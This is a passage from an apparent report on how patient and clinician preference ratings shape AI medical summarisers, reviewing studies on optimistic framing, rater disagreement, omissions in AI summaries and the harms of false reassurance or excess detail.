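Doctors faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, because patients tend to prefer doctors who give them better news. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 patients at a supportive care clinic two videos of a doctor talking to someone with advanced cancer, one more optimistic than the other. According to *Communication of Bad News to Patients*, the actors made the same number of empathetic statements and held the same posture in both videos. On a scale from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least), patients gave the more optimistic doctor a median of 15 and the other doctor 23. They ranked the doctor as trustworthy in 63 cases after the more optimistic message and in 39 after the other.

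Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, showed 220 parents of children born very early two videos of a doctor explaining a baby's brain haemorrhage. In both, the baby had a 50% chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50% chance of impairment. The doctor in the optimistic video spoke of the chances of survival and of a life without impairment, while the doctor in the pessimistic one spoke of the risks of death and impairment. Their manner also matched the framing. Most parents (89%) preferred the optimistic video. Those who saw it first also felt better informed than those who first saw the pessimistic one (4.99 against 3.86 out of 7), although both groups had heard the same odds.

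The optimistic version, which parents liked better, also left them better informed about the chance of survival. When Forth and colleagues asked the parents to recall the chances they had been given, the odds of recalling this figure correctly were four times as high after the optimistic version. Parents who got it wrong mostly remembered it as worse than it was. The result may not hold for everyone, since all these parents had a child who had survived, but it shows that people can prefer hopeful wording without wanting to be misled.

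Raters' choices alone can't separate these two preferences. Summaries S and R are both hopeful, S because it says the nodule is probably harmless and R because it doesn't mention the nodule. Someone who likes hopeful texts could prefer either to K.

In real consultations, patients who rate their doctor's communication highly may be more likely to misunderstand what their treatment can do. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life in such cases but doesn't cure the disease, but 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients gave answers that didn't show they understood this. The odds of such an answer were 1.9 times as high among the third of patients who rated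 their doctor's communication most highly as among the third who rated it lowest. For example, if 70% of the lowest third gave such answers, about 82% of the highest third would.

Weeks and colleagues conclude that doctors might be able to improve patients' understanding, but that patients might then be less satisfied with them. Their survey can't establish what causes what. Doctors who avoid discussing cure may get better ratings, or hopeful people may think well of both their treatment and their doctor. Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol objected in a letter that patients who say they expect a cure may be expressing a positive attitude rather than estimating their chances. If so, some of them understood their situation better than their answers suggest. Either way, high ratings did not indicate that patients understood they would not be cured.

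### Satisfaction and safety

Research on medical care in general is mixed on whether more satisfied patients are also safer, so developers can't assume that satisfaction is a stand-in for safety. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) used survey data on about 52,000 American adults. After adjustment for health and other differences, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death over the following years than the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients also spent more on care and were more likely to go into hospital. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to treatment they don't need. Another is that very ill people see more of their doctors and come to value them, and that the adjustment missed part of their illness.

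Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion in a systematic review of how patients' experience of care relates to its safety and effectiveness. Across 55 studies, they more often found a positive link than no link between patients' experience and the quality of their care. For example, patients with better experiences were more likely to take their medicines and use preventive services. They found less evidence on harm from medical care.

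The two findings may conflict because ratings reflect several things at once. A doctor who explains a medicine well may earn a good rating and also help the patient take it correctly, while a doctor who hands out unnecessary prescriptions may earn the same rating. A less likely explanation is that satisfaction surveys record opinions while experience surveys record what happened, since Fenton and colleagues' measure of satisfaction consisted mostly of questions about experience, such as how often doctors listened carefully and explained things clearly.

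Even the favourable evidence would not justify training a summariser on satisfaction alone. The links Doyle and colleagues found come from ordinary care, where doctors were not being trained to maximise their ratings. A summariser trained to maximise ratings might raise its score just by using warmer wording.

### What only patients can report

Patients are the best source on whether a text made them feel cared for and which words confused them, so clinicians can't correct these judgements or check them against the record. In Horr and colleagues' study, readers of the technical report asked for a glossary, and one wrote that they "would have needed to Google nearly everything". Another understood the report only because of what they already knew. Comments like these identify problems that a writer can fix, whereas a low clarity score shows only that a problem exists.

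Patients can also say what they needed and didn't get. The volunteers in Sunshine and colleagues' study asked for more specific advice about follow-up, which they could do without knowing whether the summaries were accurate. Such requests are most informative when patients are rating summaries of their own records. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their raters only imagined being the patient, and so lacked a real patient's knowledge of the condition and emotional stake in the answer. A proxy patient judging the kidney-stone summaries would have no reason to want advice about flying next week.

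Perhaps the most useful question to ask the woman is what she would do next. Shekar and colleagues asked a general form of it, with scales for how likely people were to follow the advice, look for more information or seek medical attention. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the doctors' answers and the AI's. An open question can reveal more. After reading S, the woman might say she will book a chest scan for six months' time. After K, she might say she will ask someone what a calculus is. After R, she might say she will wait for the stone to pass, which is sensible given what she read. A clinician who compares that plan with the record can see that the chest scan is missing, even if the woman gave R five stars.

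## What clinicians' ratings measure and what they miss

A clinician who reads summary R beside the scan report will see that the nodule is missing and know that this omission is dangerous, while leaving out the kidney cyst is harmless. A lay rater can't reliably make either judgement, so clinicians are the natural choice for judging whether a summary is safe. But clinicians' choices also reflect habit, lack of time and their beliefs about patients, and a model trained on those choices will learn the effects of all three.

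### Checking a summary against the record

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven GPs in England wrote 70 fictional patient records, each covering ten contacts with the practice. GPT-4 and one of the GPs each summarised every record in about 100 words, for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other GPs, who had the full record available, then rated both summaries without knowing which was which.

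| Rating | GPs' summaries | GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed it had relevant information | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Raters agreed it had nothing superfluous | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| Raters agreed its language was fit to share with a patient | 53.3% | 68.6% |
| Average overall score out of 10 | 7.39 | 7.00 |

The GPs judged GPT-4's summaries less likely than other GPs' summaries to omit important information, and more often said they would accept them without edits. But they gave the other GPs' summaries higher overall scores, and GPT-4's summary scored higher for only 25 of the 70 records. A reward model trained on those overall scores would probably give higher scores to shorter summaries, even if they omitted more.

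There is another possible explanation for the scores. The raters guessed correctly in 90% of cases whether a GP or GPT-4 had written the summary, so some may have favoured a colleague's style. (All seven GPs were also co-authors of the study.)

The GPs had the patient's record, so they could catch errors that no lay rater would suspect. One of GPT-4's summaries wrongly attributed a dose increase for a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the blood test that measures control had not been done yet.

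Clinicians can also judge how much an error matters. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found many errors in GPT-4's summaries but scored only three of them at 4 or more out of 7 for potential harm. A preference pair would lose this information, because its label is the same whether the worse summary has a trivial fault or a dangerous one.

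This kind of checking is slow. The GPs in Shemtob and colleagues' study took a median of seven minutes to read a record before summarising it, and those records were much shorter than most hospital charts. A clinician labelling hundreds of pairs may well skim the record or rely on the summaries alone. If she does, she can still recognise medical nonsense, but she is little more likely than a lay rater to notice that R omits a nodule.

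### Errors that clinicians miss

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent trial in which clinicians checked AI drafts at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model for clinicians to edit. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

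A clinician who remembers the child will probably notice an added claim, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it replaces something that was in the notes. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. The errors that remained may have been minor, since the researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records for physicians.

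If a developer turned these drafts and their edited versions into preference pairs, the 18 deleted additions would teach the model to add less, which is useful. But the 16 uncorrected abbreviations would appear in both texts, so the pairs would do almost nothing to correct that mistake. If the developer also trained the model to imitate the final documents, it would learn to repeat the mistake. Over several rounds of such training, a growing share of the model's remaining errors could be ones that clinicians don't catch.

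Omissions are likely to be among the errors that clinicians' ratings miss. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for writing clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

Seeing an AI's answer first can also change a clinician's judgement, an effect known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment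 used images, and its suggestions were wrong more often than a useful tool's would be, so the figures don't carry over to summaries. The review found no direct test of whether fluent text makes the bias worse.

### What an edit means

Developers would want a model to learn from some edits. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft reply suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

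Other edits, and decisions not to edit, are harder to interpret. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to common questions about cataract surgery rather than summaries. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. When they could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144. Some changes corrected errors, such as a claim that no needle goes into the eye. But deletions were the most common change, and the edited answers shrank from an average of 356 characters to 264.

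The surgeons did not approve of every one of the 110 drafts they left unchanged. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair, and a surgeon who would normally say two weeks left it because it was "not completely wrong". A developer who counted unchanged drafts as preferred would train the model on advice that this surgeon would not have given.

Treating clinicians' own unaided writing as the ideal would be no safer. When Sharma and colleagues asked other surgeons in the group to rate all the answers blind, those written from scratch scored lowest for accuracy, completeness and safety. They averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 when the surgeons started from a draft they could edit directly.

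Editing can also make a text less complete. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes and other physicians scored the results. The edited notes averaged 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, and the unedited drafts averaged 4.34. The difference is small, and the editors may have had good reasons for their cuts. But if each edited note were treated as better than its draft in training data, the preferred note would on average be the less complete one.

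What clinicians write day to day also depends on how much time they have. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared replies that clinicians at one American health system had sent to patients with replies that other clinicians wrote for the study when asked what they would include if they had unlimited time. The second group's replies tended to contain more empathy and more advice on what to do if things get worse.

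The team then trained three small language models to imitate replies from 144,000 real exchanges. The table shows how often several kinds of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in the models' drafts. The last column shows the rates for the same models after DPO on pairs the researchers built around the kinds of content they wanted.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models imitating real replies | Models after DPO |
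|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Contingency plan | 22% | 2% | 25% |

The imitating models learned to sound kind, but almost never asked a question or gave a contingency plan. This is consistent with models copying busy clinicians' omissions, but doesn't prove it. The clinicians' column mixes real replies with ideal ones, so busy clinicians alone may have scored lower. Models trained by imitation also tend to settle on the most common patterns and lose the rarer ones. Old replies also don't reflect guidelines that changed after the clinicians wrote them, a limitation that *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* acknowledges in its own training data.

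Even a clinician's decision to use or ignore a draft is a weak sign of its quality. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts an AI tool wrote for them. But the tool drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of messages received no reply. Many of the unused drafts may have been good answers to messages that didn't need one.

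### What clinicians think patients want

A clinician who rates a patient-facing summary has to guess what the reader cares about. Doctors make similar guesses when they recommend treatment, and they can be badly wrong. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) argues that choosing the right treatment takes "an accurate preference diagnosis" as well as a medical one. In its best-known example, as Dartmouth (2012) reports it, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did.

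Those figures are about treatment goals, and nobody seems to have measured the same gap for summaries. If summaries show the same gap, clinicians summarising a consultation about surgery would prefer texts that dwell on saving the breast, and the model would learn to give that subject the most space. Hiring more clinicians would not correct this if they shared the belief, because their labels would all have the same bias.

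Clinicians' ratings may miss how long patients want answers to be. The Indian surgeons shortened answers because they thought long ones would confuse patients, but Sharma and colleagues did not ask any patients. In Sunshine and colleagues' study of radiology summaries, it was the patients who more often wanted additions. The surgeons may still have been right about their own patients, some of whom had little schooling, but a model trained on their edits would learn to write short answers for everyone.

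### Mistakes in the record itself

Clinicians check a summary against the record, so they will usually accept a summary that repeats a mistake in the record. The patient may be the only person who can spot the mistake. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 136,815 American patients who could read their doctors' notes online, of whom 29,656 responded. One in five of the respondents who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those thought it was serious. The mistakes that patients considered very serious included wrong diagnoses, wrong medicines, the wrong side of the body and notes about a different patient.

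People who had found a mistake may have been keener to answer the survey, which would make the figure too high. Smaller surveys have found somewhat lower rates: 17.8% of 445 patients in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, and 12.4% of 210 in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*. The second paper also notes that some reported errors may really be disagreements between patient and doctor, but it cites evidence that the errors patients call very serious usually matter clinically.

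Patients know their symptoms at first hand and often correct what the notes say about them. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, 590 of the 1,655 comments patients left on their records pointed out errors, gaps or disagreements, many of them about symptoms and care. One patient in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* had a note that ruled out rectal bleeding, a possible sign of bowel cancer, when there had been some. If a summary repeated that error, a clinician comparing it with the note would have no reason to mark it down, because the note would support it.

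The same thing could happen to the woman with the kidney stone. Her record lists no history of cancer, but suppose another hospital treated her for melanoma eight years ago. The Fleischner Society's intervals don't apply to people with a known cancer, so waiting six months for the chest scan might be a mistake. Clinicians would still give summary S full marks because it matches the record. Proxy patients wouldn't notice the error either, since only she knows about the melanoma.

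Training on clinicians' choices alone would therefore teach a model to treat the record as correct. This is mostly good, because a summariser that second-guessed the notes would be dangerous. But such training would not reward the model for inviting corrections, for example by adding "Your record says you have never had cancer. Please tell us if that is wrong." A clinician might well delete those sentences as superfluous.

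### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians frequently disagree with one another, so their preferences don't form a single standard. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, two GPs scoring the same summary differed by an average of 2.04 points out of 10 when a GP had written it and 1.38 when GPT-4 had. Both figures are several times larger than the overall difference of 0.39 points between the two kinds of summary. Specialists in Armbruster and colleagues' study also disagreed, seldom flagging the same answers as potentially harmful.

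Ratings of texts written for patients vary in the same way. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, clinicians assessed AI-drafted letters explaining the advice of a specialist cancer panel. They thought most drafts needed only low to moderate editing, but they varied widely in their willingness to recommend such drafts to colleagues, apparently even when the drafts were equally good. Too few clinicians rated the same letters to show how much of this variation came from the raters and how much from the letters.

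Seegmiller and colleagues measured agreement by having three clinicians reply to the same 40 patient messages. They then asked how useful one clinician's reply would be as a draft for another. Precision, $P$, is the share of the draft that the second clinician could keep, and recall, $R$, is the share of the second clinician's own reply that the draft already covers. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

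A score of 1 means the draft needs no changes, and 0 means none of it is usable. The clinicians averaged 0.24, so by this measure a colleague's reply would save only about a quarter of the editing. The best AI system in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, so its drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as another clinician's was.

Agreement was higher (0.62) on the broad kinds of content to include, such as empathy or a question about symptoms, but it was only 0.06 for contingency plans. Some clinicians said such plans burden patients more than they help.

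These scores probably understate how much clinicians would agree as raters. The measure assumes that a clinician would keep editing a draft until it had the same content as the reply she would have written, but the Indian surgeons did not edit three-quarters of their drafts. Two doctors who would write different replies may still choose the same one from a pair.

Where clinicians do disagree, training can make the model strongly favour the version that a narrow majority prefers. Suppose that two versions of summary S differ only in a line telling the woman to come back at once if she develops a fever, which can mean that the urine behind the stone is infected. If 55% of clinicians prefer the version with the line, the gap in reward is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of writing that version rather than the other by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which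 is about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.1$. A model that originally wrote the two versions equally often would now include the warning about 88% of the time. If 55% had preferred the version without the line, the model would omit the warning just as often.

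## Harm from summaries that reassure too much or leave things out

A summariser that has learned to leave out a fever warning or a lung nodule does harm only when someone relies on its summary. Summary R omits the nodule, so the woman with the kidney stone would think the scan found nothing else. She wouldn't ask for the chest CT, and nobody would arrange it for her. If the nodule were cancer, which is unlikely, her doctors would find it only after it had spread. In other illnesses, a patient with a false belief about her chances might choose a treatment she would otherwise have refused.

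A late diagnosis can still be prevented at any step. Her GP may read the radiologist's report and order the scan, or she may open the full report herself. No study seems to have followed patients from an AI summary to a late diagnosis, so the evidence on each step comes mostly from care without AI.

### Results that never reach the patient

*Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results* (2009), on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a review by Casalino and colleagues of more than 5,400 medical records at 23 primary care practices. Kram (2009) reports in *Some Patients Are Not Notified of Abnormal Test Results* that for 135 of 1,889 abnormal results, or 7.1%, the record didn't show that anyone had told the patient. Some of these patients may have been told by phone without anyone noting it, so the true rate could be lower.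 HealthLeaders Media (2009) adds that some patients had heard that "no news is good news". A patient who follows that rule will believe that her result was normal if nobody passes it on. R is more misleading than silence because it explicitly gives her good news.

Clinicians also overlook results. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, almost a third of primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Affairs health system said that in the previous two weeks they had seen at least one patient whose treatment was significantly delayed by a missed result. Imaging results were among those they most often reported as missed, and cancer was the most common late diagnosis. The survey counted clinicians rather than patients, so it can't show how often clinicians miss nodules. *Prioritization of Free-Text Clinical Documents* reports that 8% to 26% of abnormal outpatient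 results, including some that suggest cancer, don't get timely follow-up.

An incidental nodule is especially easy to overlook. The emergency doctor who ordered the scan won't see the woman again, so her GP has to notice one line in a report about a kidney stone. Almost half of the clinicians in the Veterans Affairs survey said they often didn't know what the results meant when patients asked them about tests ordered by specialists.

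A patient who knows about her nodule can catch such a mistake by asking when her scan is. According to *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*, general practices in the UK mostly rely on patients to contact them for results and have no fail-safe for those who don't. The woman can't ask about a finding she has never heard of, so this step in the causal chain doesn't need statistical evidence.

### How an all-clear delays care

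*Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about possible cancer symptoms and not been diagnosed with cancer. In 15 of the studies, reassurance was a reason for later delay. One patient with bowel cancer had done nothing about bleeding for about two years because a colonoscopy had found no problem.

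The largest differences in the review come from a study that compared time to diagnosis among 242 people with bowel cancer.

| What happened early on | Months to diagnosis if it happened | Months to diagnosis if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The patient received a diagnosis other than cancer | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| A doctor said not to worry, or to keep watching the symptoms | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Nobody explained the next steps | 8.2 | 3.4 |

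These are correlations. Cancers with vague symptoms take longer to diagnose regardless of what the doctor says, and doctors are also more likely to mistake them for something harmless. A wrong first diagnosis can delay the doctor as well as the patient. Most of the studies in the review relied on the memories of people with cancer, and Renzi and colleagues warn that patients who feel guilty about waiting may not remember their reasons accurately.

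Two of the studies followed women over time and had comparison groups. They found that women who had discovered a breast lump themselves examined their breasts less often after a biopsy showed that it was benign. This is better evidence that an all-clear changes behaviour, though it doesn't show that the change delayed any cancer diagnosis.

The row about next steps matters most for a summariser, because a summary can easily include or omit them. In the interviews for *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, people said they had not gone back to the doctor because they lacked advice about what to do if symptoms returned. Some thought they should ignore their symptoms because their tests had been normal.

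R differs from these cases in two ways. Many of the all-clears in the review may have been correct when the doctor gave them, whereas the woman's record already shows something that needs checking. She also has no symptoms to ignore, since a 7 mm nodule rarely causes any. If she developed a cough a year later, she might remember the scan as fine and wait to see a doctor.

### Treatment chosen on false hopes

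Softening a fact can harm even a patient who attends every appointment. In *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998) studied 917 patients at five American hospitals who had either advanced lung cancer or colon cancer that had spread to the liver. They asked the patients whether they would prefer treatment to extend life or care focused on comfort.

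Patients who expected to live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of choosing life-extending treatment as patients who thought they had at least a 10% chance of dying within that time. If 30% of the less hopeful group chose it, about 53% of the more hopeful group would. The difference was largest among patients who put their chance of surviving six months above 90% when their doctors put it at 10% or less. Patients overestimated their chances of survival, while doctors' estimates were fairly accurate. Patients who wanted life-extending treatment were more likely to receive aggressive treatment, but after adjustment for their condition, they were no more likely to be alive six months later.

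This doesn't prove that hope changed their choices. People determined to keep fighting may give higher estimates, as Weinfurt and colleagues argued about a later survey. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability* found a similar link among 144 people with lung cancer. Those who understood their prognosis had 0.39 times the odds of wanting life-prolonging treatment, but the link was clear only after adjusting for other differences between the groups. The two studies make it plausible that a falsely hopeful summary would change some patients' choices, but neither can show how many.

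Patients are also unlikely to notice that they have the wrong idea. The ASCO Post reports a study by Gramling and colleagues in which 68% of 236 people with advanced cancer rated their chances of survival differently from their oncologists, nearly always more hopefully. Only one in ten of these patients knew that the oncologist disagreed, so the others had no obvious reason to ask about it.

### How often AI summaries omit or invent facts

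The most detailed figures come from three studies of 2023 versions of GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced that model, so the rates are historical. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested their own product, which wrote clinician-facing notes from 25 mock GP consultations in 18 experiments. Kornblith's study covered clinician-facing summaries of 100 emergency visits. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) produced 50 patient-facing summaries of hospital stays, and two resident physicians reviewed each one.

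| Text | Omissions | Unsupported statements | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 notes of GP consultations | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 286 major omissions, 84 major unsupported statements |
| 100 emergency summaries | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries | Average potential harm 0.57 out of 7 |
| 50 patient-facing summaries | 24 of 100 reviews | 4 of 100 reviews | Safety concerns in 18 of 100 reviews |

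Asgari and colleagues counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They stress that 44% of unsupported statements were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major unsupported statements by more than three to one. The notes averaged 3.8 omissions each, similar to the figure of about four per human-written note in an earlier study they cite.

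How much GPT-4 left out depended heavily on the developers' instructions. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues changed the prompt in several ways, such as telling the model to be highly detailed and to include all important negative findings. Major omissions in the 25 notes fell from 61 to 0.

Zaretsky and colleagues had asked for summaries at the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old, and the average length fell from 1,520 words to 338. They think this explains many of the omissions, because short sentences and a single page leave little room for a complicated case. They didn't compare prompts to test this, but Asgari and colleagues' results make it believable. In one case, a reviewer saw a safety risk in a summary that omitted two nonspecific imaging findings, which is very close to what R does.

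Zaretsky and colleagues worried less about omissions than about unsupported statements, because patients could still read the original document. That safeguard is weak, since the originals were much harder to read and someone with a short summary that seems complete has little reason to open the long version.

Newer tools still make both kinds of error. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, about an Epic tool that summarises charts for clinicians. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Even a good summary leaves out most of a chart, but the tool can't report a nodule from a note it never used. When it regenerated a summary, the new version matched the old one in meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs, so a fact could appear in one version and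 not the other.

The "twelve percent" in the title is the share of 40,452 facts that an automatic detector flagged as unsupported. The researchers had checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries, where the two disagreed on 3% of the facts, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower. The figure also doesn't separate trivial errors from dangerous ones.

The evidence on patient-facing texts is also mixed. The review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reports clinically relevant unsupported statements and distorted qualifiers (words such as "mild" or "possible") in about 2% to 7% of AI explanations of scans. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary for clinicians changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". The opposite error, changing "severe" to "moderate",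 would be falsely reassuring.

Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) covers a study in which researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid trained small open models on plain-language versions of 50 medical reports. Experts in accessible writing, not patients or clinicians, wrote these versions. All four families of models removed key clinical details from some texts and invented or altered facts in others. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the study is a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

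*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* notes that published rates of unsupported statements run from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates cannot be compared directly, because some researchers count sentences and others count whole summaries or reviews. The paper also cites an earlier review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

### Low averages and rare disasters

The average harm score in Kornblith's study was low, at 0.57, where 1 stands for passing distress or inconvenience. But three errors scored 4 or more, meaning possible permanent harm. Two of these were omissions, one of a stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement. In the third, GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. This error was partly a product of the research, because GPT-4 was filling a gap where someone had removed identifying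 details from the note. A single physician scored all the errors, so another might have ranked them differently.

More recent work suggests that serious errors can persist even when average performance is good. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot in which reviewers found omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes, and errors that could cause serious or imminent harm in 5.3%.

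An average rating can hide the harm from a summary like R. Suppose that 1,000 women with the same scan receive R, that 2% of their nodules are cancer, and that half the women get the chest CT anyway because a GP reads the report. Ten cancers then go unchecked. If all ten progress from early to late stage before anyone finds them, five-year survival falls from 65% to 10%, which means five or six more deaths. This estimate is high because 2% is an upper limit and doctors would still find some of the ten cancers in time. The other 990 women are not harmed. If a developer asked all 1,000 a year later whether R had been a good summary, almost all could honestly say yes.

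A doctor who checks the text can prevent some of this harm. According to epocrates, Grolleau and colleagues had newer reasoning models draft summaries of hospital stays in a ten-week pilot at Stanford in 2026, and concluded that such systems may carry "minimal safety risk". But hospital doctors received every draft and could edit or ignore it, whereas a patient who calls up a summary in a portal may be the first person to read it.

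### Reassurance that the facts support

Comfort is a benefit when the facts justify it. The woman's stone should pass by itself and her nodule is probably harmless. A summary that left out either fact would worry her more than necessary, which is also a failure to inform her. Patients don't always work out good news for themselves, and *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’* points out that a normal result is unlikely to reassure anyone unless someone communicates it properly.

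A lack of kindness can delay care as well. In ten of the studies Renzi and colleagues reviewed, patients felt a doctor had dismissed their symptoms, and some put off going back because they were afraid of looking foolish. One woman with breast cancer still remembered how a doctor had laughed at her worry more than 20 years earlier. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication* describes patients who felt abandoned because the doctor never contacted them again after they learned their prognosis, and others who felt supported by a doctor who told them. A developer who made summaries cold to avoid false reassurance could therefore give patients another reason to stay away.

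Training on patients' ratings may well make summaries more comforting, but that need not make them less accurate. The MGRI blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which AI versions of brain and spine scan reports had a calmer tone than the originals and few clinically relevant errors. It may be harder to simplify a text safely than to make it more comforting. The review of radiology summaries cites work by Lee and colleagues in which AI texts became inaccurate when simplified below about the reading level of a 16-year-old.

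Renzi and colleagues recommend that doctors who give an all-clear also explain what remains uncertain, which symptoms need attention and how to get help. A summary can do the same in a friendly tone. Nothing in R needs to be cut, not even "good news", because the stone does explain the pain. The two sentences about the nodule from summary S would add 38 words. The woman would probably worry more than if she had read R alone, and some of that worry would be warranted.

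## Harm from summaries that tell too much

Summary K omits nothing, but it could still harm the woman with the kidney stone. She might overlook the one instruction she has to follow, or worry about a cyst that will never trouble her. She might start to notice pain in her back after reading about "degenerative change", or ask for tests on findings that need none. Rewriting K in plain English would help, but the summary would still list five findings with the important one in the middle.

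### Instructions that get lost

The best-known experiments on giving people less information are about choosing a hospital. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) showed 303 working-age adults data on hospital cost and quality and tested what they understood. People who received less information understood the important figures better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. Simpler presentation helped people who were weak with numbers the most. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007) gives the full account.

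*Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* only partly confirms this. People who saw seven quality measures understood less than people who saw three, but no particular amount of information reliably led to the best choice of hospital. People also found seven measures more useful than three. If the same holds for summaries, a lay rater could prefer a more detailed text that patients would understand less well.

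Education and skill with words and numbers also strongly affected comprehension, so extra detail may cause the most trouble for people with less schooling. Panels of lay raters such as Afolabi and colleagues' do not include these people.

A table of hospital ratings is a different kind of text from a scan summary, and there is little direct evidence about scan summaries. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) cites a review of 18 studies of more readable medical reports, none of which tested what people remembered. So it is plausible that some patients would miss K's line about the chest scan, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

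### Worry

In the United States, a rule that took effect in 2021 requires health systems to release nearly all test results to patients immediately, often before a clinician has looked at them. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 people who used patient portals at four academic medical centres. After seeing their results, 16.5% of people with abnormal results felt more worried, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. Even so, 95.3% of those with abnormal results wanted to keep receiving results immediately.

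Fewer than one in five of the people invited took part, and those who did were mostly white and highly educated, so support for immediate access may be lower among patients in general. Some people prefer to wait. According to *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, when a Dutch portal let users choose a delay, most chose one day, although some later shortened it. Parents of children with cancer preferred to hear abnormal results from the child's doctor.

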